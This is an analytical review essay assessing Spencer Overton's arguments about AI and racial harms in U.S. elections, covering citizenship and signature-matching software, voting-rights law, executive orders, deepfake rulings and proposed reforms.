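The finding for Asian registrants seems to conflict with another that Overton cites. Alexandros Karakasidis and Evaggelia Pitoura (2019) tested name-matching algorithms on the fifty most common names in each racial group, using only names that belonged overwhelmingly to one group. The algorithms made more errors on Asian American names than on white or Black ones, partly because many of the Asian American ones are short and use the same vowels. Their test used names alone, while ERIC also compares other details, which may be why the problem did not show up in Wisconsin.

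The effect of a small mismatch between records depends on the rule for handling it. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of record-matching methods, cites Georgia's "exact match" law, under which a typing error or variant spelling could put a voter's registration on hold.

### Citizenship checks since 2025

The biggest recent change in automated roll checks came in 2025, when the Trump administration rebuilt SAVE, a federal system for looking up immigration status. The Texas Tribune reported that states could now check voters' citizenship by submitting their Social Security numbers in batches for free, but that the Social Security data behind the system is often outdated for naturalized citizens. By 2026 SAVE had processed more than 59 million voter queries, according to PolitiFact.

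SAVE can flag very few people and still be wrong about a large share of them. In Charlotte County, Florida, it flagged 15 of 176,000 names as noncitizens, and PolitiFact reports that two of the 15 had already sent in proof of naturalization. In one Texas county, more than half of the flagged voters were citizens, according to *What Is the SAVE System?*, a guide from the voting-rights group Campaign Legal Center. The Department of Homeland Security has had to correct information it gave to five states.

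The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the department had cut its accuracy target from 99 to 97 percent, and that actual accuracy had slipped to 98 percent in 2025. The 98 percent figure measures how often staff answered correctly in manual reviews, not the accuracy of all 59 million queries.

SAVE is a database lookup that many technologists would not call AI, but it illustrates Overton's point about proxies. Although the system doesn't use race, its errors fall heavily on naturalized citizens, most of whom are people of color. These reports don't give the race of the people wrongly flagged, so the racial gap is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

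### How software checks a signature

Americans cast 43 percent of their votes by mail or absentee ballot in 2020. Officials rejected 560,826 mail ballots, 32.8 percent of them (about 184,000) because the signature did not match. Many counties had no signature software, so this total does not show how often software was at fault.

Where a county uses software, the program compares the width, height, symmetry and stroke directions of the signature on the envelope with those on file, and scores how likely the two are to match. In many counties, a score above a set threshold is enough to verify the ballot, and people examine the rest. Washington's rules, in the Washington Administrative Code's *Examination of signature verification system*, require the software to have a threshold that counties can adjust. Guidance from the Washington Secretary of State (2024) adds that a different person, not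 software, must review any signature that fails the first check, so a program there can approve a ballot but can't reject one by itself.

Human review doesn't necessarily remove a bias in the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software approves 90 percent of white voters' envelopes and 80 percent of Vietnamese American voters', and that reviewers reject 5 percent of the rest from each group. They would then reject 0.5 percent of all white voters' ballots and 1 percent of all Vietnamese American voters' ballots.

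Overton has reason to expect such a difference because vendors generally train these tools on English handwriting and often on signatures from other places. But he has no error rates by race for the products counties use. The accuracy range he gives, from 74 to about 96 percent, is based on a 2015 survey of handwriting research.

### What the Washington figures can support

Overton cites Washington State as evidence of a racial gap. In 2020, counties there rejected Black voters' ballots over signature problems four times as often as white voters' ballots (2.49 versus 0.63 percent), according to the Washington State Auditor. These figures combine mismatched signatures with envelopes that voters forgot to sign, and matching software did not cause the missing signatures. After the auditors accounted for age, county and other factors, Black voters' ballots were still about twice as likely to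 be rejected.

Overton notes that only one of the state's 39 counties used signature software. The statewide gap therefore can't be attributed to AI. To test the software's effect, someone would have to compare rejection rates by race in that county before and after it adopted the software.

People made most of these decisions, and their standards varied a great deal. For mismatches alone, ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to fail as ballots in another. Yet when the auditors examined more than 7,200 signatures, they agreed with the counties in an estimated 98.7 percent of cases and found no sign of racial bias in the close calls. They could not explain the racial gap. (They used signature software for their own first pass, which makes the audit a poor witness against it.)

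Later figures show a smaller difference. Allard, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State*, estimated that counties rejected 1.3 percent of Black voters' ballots, 1.5 percent of Hispanic and Asian voters' and 0.9 percent of white voters' in general elections from 2020 to 2024. These rates include late ballots, which the auditors left out, so they are not directly comparable with the auditors' rates. Local gaps can be much wider than the state average. InvestigateWest's *Latino voters have higher than average ballot signature rejection rates in Washington* found that in the eight counties with the largest share of potential Latino voters, voters with Hispanic-sounding names were nearly four times as likely as others to have a ballot rejected for a mismatched signature.

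Overton concedes that software may be less biased than people when there are many items to review, but he answers that "bias is bias". That is a fair reason to measure the software's bias, but it doesn't help a county choose between a biased program and biased clerks. If the clerks are more biased, a county that turns down the program would reject more ballots from voters of color.

### Why intent matters in court

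The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection offers little help against unintended bias. Since *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court has required proof that officials meant to discriminate by race. A county that buys software to save money has no such intent, even if the results differ by race. State courts often read their own constitutions the same way.

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was supposed to fill this gap, because it lets plaintiffs rely on results. *Brnovich* made that difficult even before the latest ruling. The Court reasoned that a rule that works for at least 98 percent of voters, minority and white alike, is unlikely to violate the section. In the audit, Washington's counties accepted 97.5 percent of Black voters' ballots and 99.4 percent of white voters' ballots. A judge may conclude from those numbers that the system works, although the counties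 rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate of white voters' ballots.

Overton gives the example of an official who moves early-voting hours on a program's advice. If the official's aim is partisan, there is no racial intent to prove, even when most of the voters affected are people of color.

*Louisiana v. Callais* then narrowed Section 2 in another way. Louisiana had drawn its second majority-Black district to comply with the section, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the Court decided under its revised standards that Section 2 had not required the district. In a dissent that Thakur quotes, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that plaintiffs will now have to show a "race-based motive" as well as dilution. An article in Just Security similarly argues that the Court reduced the section to a restatement of the constitutional ban.

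Those are critics' readings. When a program wrongly flags a voter's registration or signature, the voter's complaint is about access to the ballot, not about a map, and *Brnovich* still governs such complaints. The ruling does more damage to Overton's claim that a faulty voice assistant dilutes Latino votes, because that theory borrows from the kind of case the Court has now restricted. If judges also require evidence of motive in access cases, his prediction that Section 2 will miss unintended harms will be close to correct.

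Overton gives less weight to laws that apply regardless of motive or race. The National Voter Registration Act limits how quickly most states can remove a voter suspected of having moved, and Huber and colleagues note that a federal appeals court relied on such protections in 2019 to stop Indiana from removing voters immediately based on database matches. The Voting Rights Act's language provisions require some jurisdictions to offer election information in Spanish or other languages, and might apply to a state chatbot that answers only in English.

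Lawsuits over ballot signature checks have had mixed results. Three Washington counties agreed to reforms after the UCLA Voting Rights Project sued, according to InvestigateWest's *Reforms coming to WA elections after three counties settle*. In 2025, the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld signature checking itself, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Washington Supreme Court Upholds Signature Verification Process in Vet Voice v. Hobbs*. Future plaintiffs there will probably have to challenge how particular counties check signatures.

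## Why Overton rejects colorblind rules, what he proposes and how others responded

A colorblind rule takes no account of race, as when a county runs every ballot through the same check or a company applies one standard to every post. Overton does not argue against such rules at length in his 2025 article. He mentions colorblindness once, to say that neither it nor "free speech" should serve as "magic words" that end debate about regulation. Readers have to infer the rest of his argument from remarks elsewhere.

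Some of Overton's reasons for rejecting colorblind rules are historical. Photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, and the companies did not properly fix the fault for years. Search engines returned pictures of children playing for "white girls" and pornography for "Black girls." These failures could happen without data on a user's race or a racist designer. Overton also thinks homogenization can make a uniform rule work worse for minorities.

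Overton also cites the legal scholar Anita Allen to argue that generic privacy bills protect people of color poorly, and he asks for more "racially inclusive" ones. This is the weakest step in his argument because he does not say what such a law would contain, and a strict ban on selling phone location data would have kept the Floyd protesters out of Mobilewalla's report even if the law never mentioned race.

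These examples support checking how a system performs for each racial group, because a good overall score can hide poor performance for one group. They give much less support to treating the groups differently. A developer who had tested the photo software on Black faces could have fixed it with better training pictures, and the finished product would still have applied one rule to everyone. Overton asks for both testing by race and treating racial groups differently without separating the two, though the law treats them very differently.

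Overton makes the case more openly, and with better examples, in *Ethnonationalism by Algorithm* (Howard Law Journal, April 2026). Ignoring race in design, he writes, "does not create neutrality" but entrenches the values and data of the people already best represented. Facebook's delivery software showed advertisements for lumber jobs disproportionately to white men and those for taxi drivers disproportionately to Black users, although the advertisers had set neutral criteria. Another study linked tax authority software to audit rates three to five times as high for Black taxpayers claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit as for non-Black taxpayers. Finding either pattern required sorting the results by race.

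### Four principles and their measures

Overton offers principles rather than a bill because he thinks no single law could cover so many harms. He proposes measures for each principle, some much closer to ready for enactment than others.

Overton's principle of anticipating racial harms puts a duty of care on developers. They would study how a system could deceive voters or suppress votes, and consult voting rights experts, campaign strategists and community groups. They would submit the system to realistic tests before release and independent monitoring afterwards. Election offices would buy only from vendors that complied. A legislature could require the tests, but it could hardly enact the duty as Overton words it. He would have developers not design systems with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility" of facilitating racial harm to democracy. Any model that writes good Spanish could help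 someone pose as a Latino voter, so the rule would cover nearly every chatbot on the market.

Overton proposes helping vulnerable election offices with measures such as multifactor authentication and support from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. This help requires funding more than new law, and it has become harder to get because CISA cut back its election security work in 2025.

To protect pluralism and prevent discrimination, Overton proposes that developers and users of AI assess its racial impact before and after deployment, commission independent audits and publish the disparities. People would review the registrations and ballot signatures that software flags. Audits are specific enough to enact, and New York City already requires them for automated hiring tools. Election offices that use such software normally have people review the flagged cases already, so they would only have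 to add a count of the results by race, using estimates where they lack racial data. Overton's call for "proactive design efforts" against homogenization is much vaguer, and no inspector could tell from it whether a company had complied.

Overton proposes countering disinformation by banning the use of generative AI to defraud people about the time, place or manner of an election. The ban would cover a message giving the wrong election day, and it is the closest to ready of his measures. When he wrote, some states prohibited deceptive election practices, but only a few of their laws covered online lies about voting. Nineteen states had laws on AI in campaigns by July 2024, and more followed in 2025. Federal regulators had restricted AI voices in robocalls, but the Federal Election Commission declined in September 2024 to write a rule specifically for deepfakes.

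Under the same principle, Overton calls for watermarks, standards for recording where content came from, and disclosure of how platforms target election advertisements. He would also stop AI systems from stoking "cultural anxiety or racial polarization", a description that could fit many lawful advertisements about immigration.

The accountability principle contains the most concrete legal changes. Federal officials, state attorneys general and private citizens could enforce new AI laws, which would avoid the dispute over who may sue under Section 11(b). Legislators would regulate software that flags voters for removal, stop bots from filing challenges and protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

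Overton also proposes that Congress declare that Section 230 does not protect providers of generative AI from liability for what their tools create. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to that effect in 2023, but it expired when that Congress ended. Removing the protection would not by itself give voters grounds to sue. Someone who got the wrong polling place from a chatbot would still need a law that made the error a legal wrong.

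Overton's boldest proposal is nationwide preclearance. State and local officials would need federal approval for every AI-created map or voting rule that applies to federal elections, and for the datasets and algorithms behind it. Overton argues that *Shelby County* does not block this, because his rule would apply everywhere and not just in selected places. That reading is reasonable, but the plan has practical problems. Officials could try to escape review by having a person redraw the last few lines of a map. Including maps is also odd, since the article sets redistricting aside as a minor AI problem. Federal officials would decide what counts as discriminatory, so in late 2026 that power would belong to an administration hostile to the main method of detecting unintended discrimination. Congress has not adopted the idea.

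### The Trump orders and a narrower bill

When Overton drafted the principles, a 2023 order by President Biden directed federal agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the month the article appeared. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14,179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and described earlier protections as products of "ideological bias". In April the White House budget office replaced its guidance to agencies. According to the Howard Law Journal article, the new guidance still required testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact systems, but dropped the instructions to look for racial proxies and disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on racial groups, intended or not.

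Two later orders went beyond removing rules. Executive Order 14,319, from July 2025, limits federal agencies to language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Executive Order 14,365, from that December, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

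Overton interprets all this as ethnonationalism, an ideology that defines national belonging by shared ancestry, culture and language. He grants that industrial motives probably played a part, but says the effect on the people left out is the same. The orders did remove checks that could reveal racial gaps, but they are weaker evidence of a racial project, because an administration that only wanted faster AI might have dropped the same checks. A desire for faster AI explains the July order less well, because that order gave vendors a new requirement to meet.

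Overton overstates what the July order does. He says it bars agencies from buying AI "fine-tuned to reduce racial bias", but the provisions he quotes require accuracy and forbid developers to deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments". Retraining a model to misunderstand Black speakers less often would make it more accurate. The standards apply only to language models, so they would not cover signature software. His more modest claim, that vague terms will deter vendors from working on bias, is more plausible.

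Overton responds to the orders by proposing the Equitable AI in Government Act, a statute that would turn their broad principles into checkable duties for federal agencies and their contractors. An agency would first decide whether a planned use of AI could plausibly cause material harm in areas such as policing, public benefits or voting. If so, an independent auditor would examine the training data, test for bias and compare using the system with doing the job without AI. The agency would have to follow the auditor's recommendations, test the system under real conditions, repeat the audit every year and offer people human review. It could not microtarget anyone without independent review, public disclosure and consent. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue over violations.

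The bill would do little for elections directly, because it covers counties, campaigns and chatbot companies only when they are working for the federal government. SAVE, the citizenship check, is federal, but the Howard Law Journal article's definition of AI excludes conventional software that follows rules people wrote, which may leave SAVE out. Overton hopes that states and cities will copy the bill. That seems more feasible than getting it through Congress, where Trump could veto it. The December order's proposal for federal legislation to override state AI laws exempts laws on a state's own purchase and use of AI. A state that made its election offices audit their signature software would therefore be a less likely target than Colorado.

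### Free speech and the deepfake rulings

American law strongly protects political speech, including some deliberate lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. Officials with the power to punish deceptive political speech may treat their opponents' jokes and exaggerations as deception.

Overton concedes that a ban on all deepfakes would be hard to defend in court, but he argues that legislators in other fields write laws to fit constitutional limits and that private companies can act where government may not. The ban on lies about voting procedure has direct support from the Supreme Court, which said in a footnote to *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about "voting requirements and procedures".

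Rulings since 2024 suggest that broader laws are vulnerable. California passed a law that year against distributing materially deceptive content about candidates near an election, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, comparing it to a hammer where the state needed a scalpel, and struck it down in August 2025. He also ruled that Section 230 overrode a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label such content. In January 2025, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's deepfake law on grounds of standing and delay, without deciding the free speech question.

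These laws also protect different people from the ones Overton worries about. In *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, Goldberg (2025) transcribed committee hearings on the new state laws and categorized the risks legislators described, which included threats to election security, their own reputations and the public's access to true information. Goldberg concludes that the new laws focus on candidates and information, while older laws focus on voting rights. A fake crowd of Black activists may not show a candidate, so a law about candidates' likenesses could miss it even if judges upheld the law.

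In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation as its own protected expression, so a legislature probably could not order Facebook to judge racist abuse of Black users more severely. Facebook could choose to do so, but Thakur raises the possibility that companies such as Meta prefer race-neutral systems because they want to avoid conservative criticism or stay in line with the administration.

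### Equal protection and the charge of quotas

Supporters of colorblindness also make a moral argument that government should treat people as individuals and cannot end racial discrimination by practicing it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended most race-conscious college admissions, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it".

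The administration also makes an argument about truth. In its July order, it cites an AI model that changed the race of historical figures, as Google's Gemini did. In its December order, it warns that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. For example, if 10 percent of a county's registered Black voters and 5 percent of its registered white voters had moved away, a perfectly accurate program for identifying them would flag Black voters at twice the rate. A rule demanding equal rates would force the county to overlook some people who had left or flag some who had not.

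Overton answers in the Howard Law Journal article that disparate impact law does not require equal rates. He cites the lawyer Chiraag Bains, who points out that plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, that defendants can then justify it, and that federal employment law bans quotas. Colorado's law requires "reasonable care" against foreseeable discrimination. An auditor might also do better to compare wrong flags instead of all flags, as Huber and colleagues did in Wisconsin. The perfect program in the imaginary county would then show no gap.

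Critics can still argue that cautious officials will adjust the numbers to avoid a lawsuit. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who had done well. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in the same case that disparate impact law and equal protection would eventually conflict.

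The legal risk therefore depends on what officials do with an audit. Overton argues that a policy does not trigger the strictest judicial review just because it detects discrimination and adopts a less discriminatory alternative. Officials could therefore count errors by race and retrain the software for everyone, but setting an easier signature threshold for Black voters would probably fail the strictest review. Overton is not certain that courts will continue to allow even the first approach. He writes that reform of the Supreme Court may be necessary if courts forbid officials to study racial effects at all.

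Overton has a strong reply to the charge of ideology, which is that the administration's own standards are unclear. A vendor cannot know whether officials will call a model truthful or biased when it rejects false claims about fraud in the 2020 election. But his own principle against stoking cultural anxiety is also unclear, and a hostile official could use it against Black activists.

### Abolition and the borderline cases

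Some critics would keep AI out of democratic processes altogether, because a company that signs up to good principles can look trustworthy without changing much. Overton cites Vincent Southerland, who similarly argues that commissions meant to give communities control over police surveillance technology may end up legitimizing it. Overton takes the worry seriously, but he replies that politicians and companies will adopt AI anyway to gain an advantage, and that the fair-minded people among them need guidance. He also thinks demands for abolition may push companies toward real reform, and he accepts that a different approach could be justified if companies consistently fail to act.

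Abolishing AI is easier to imagine in election offices than in campaigns. A county can stop using signature-matching software, but nobody can take back the language models that campaigns and foreign operatives already have.

Overton raises hard cases for his own position. He asks whether the law should forbid subtle messages that reduce anti-Black bias, covert ones that raise turnout among Latino, Asian American and Black voters, or accurate histories of racism that make some readers hostile or anxious. He says hard questions are no reason to give up on regulation, but he does not answer these.

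If covert influence is what makes a message wrong, the first two kinds are wrong too, however good their purpose. They may be acceptable if the wrong is racial harm, but then an official has to judge which causes deserve an exception. The 2026 bill is closer to the first view, since its limits on microtargeting by agencies apply regardless of race and make no exception for good causes. The histories are an easier case because a law against accurate accounts of the past would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

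### How others have used the article

The orders and court opinions on the other side oppose race-conscious rules in general rather than replying to Overton, and several are older than his article. Goldberg's paper engages with him directly but briefly, citing his draft in a literature review for the claim that AI can worsen existing inequalities through targeted attacks and disproportionate harm to minorities. Its main argument, that new deepfake laws should fill gaps in older laws, partly supports his view of existing law. The paper does not test his evidence on race, and Goldberg thanks him for advice.

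Overton's work has also received attention through interviews. The American Constitution Society, a progressive legal group, covered AI's possible benefits as well as its racial harms in its podcast *The Impact of AI on Elections and Multiracial Democracy* (2024). In *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Overton about his later article. The podcast *US Election Special w/ Spencer Overton* listed the Iowa article as further reading, next to a piece arguing that people exaggerate AI's effect on elections.

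Some of the work extending Overton's argument comes from his own institution. The Multiracial Democracy Project (2026) started a technology initiative in January 2026 with Thakur as its director, and Overton helped organize a meeting on antidiscrimination law and AI with professors from Harvard and Stanford. In an essay against race-neutrality, Thakur thanks Overton for comments and develops the position as an ally, so the essay is not an independent test of it.

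Overton has also written the companion article on AI's benefits. GW Law (2025) announced its publication in the Utah Law Review in April 2025, though his Howard article a year later still listed it as forthcoming. In a keynote on the same subject, *Analyzing the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence to Racially Inclusive Democracy* (2025), he argued that AI could be transformative but that the people and systems now shaping it may weaken racial equity, sometimes unintentionally. The uses he has in mind are fairly modest. AI could take over database work and fundraising emails, freeing volunteers to meet voters in person (GW Law, 2024). It could also help the more than 8 million voting-age citizens who do not speak English well enough to vote in English.
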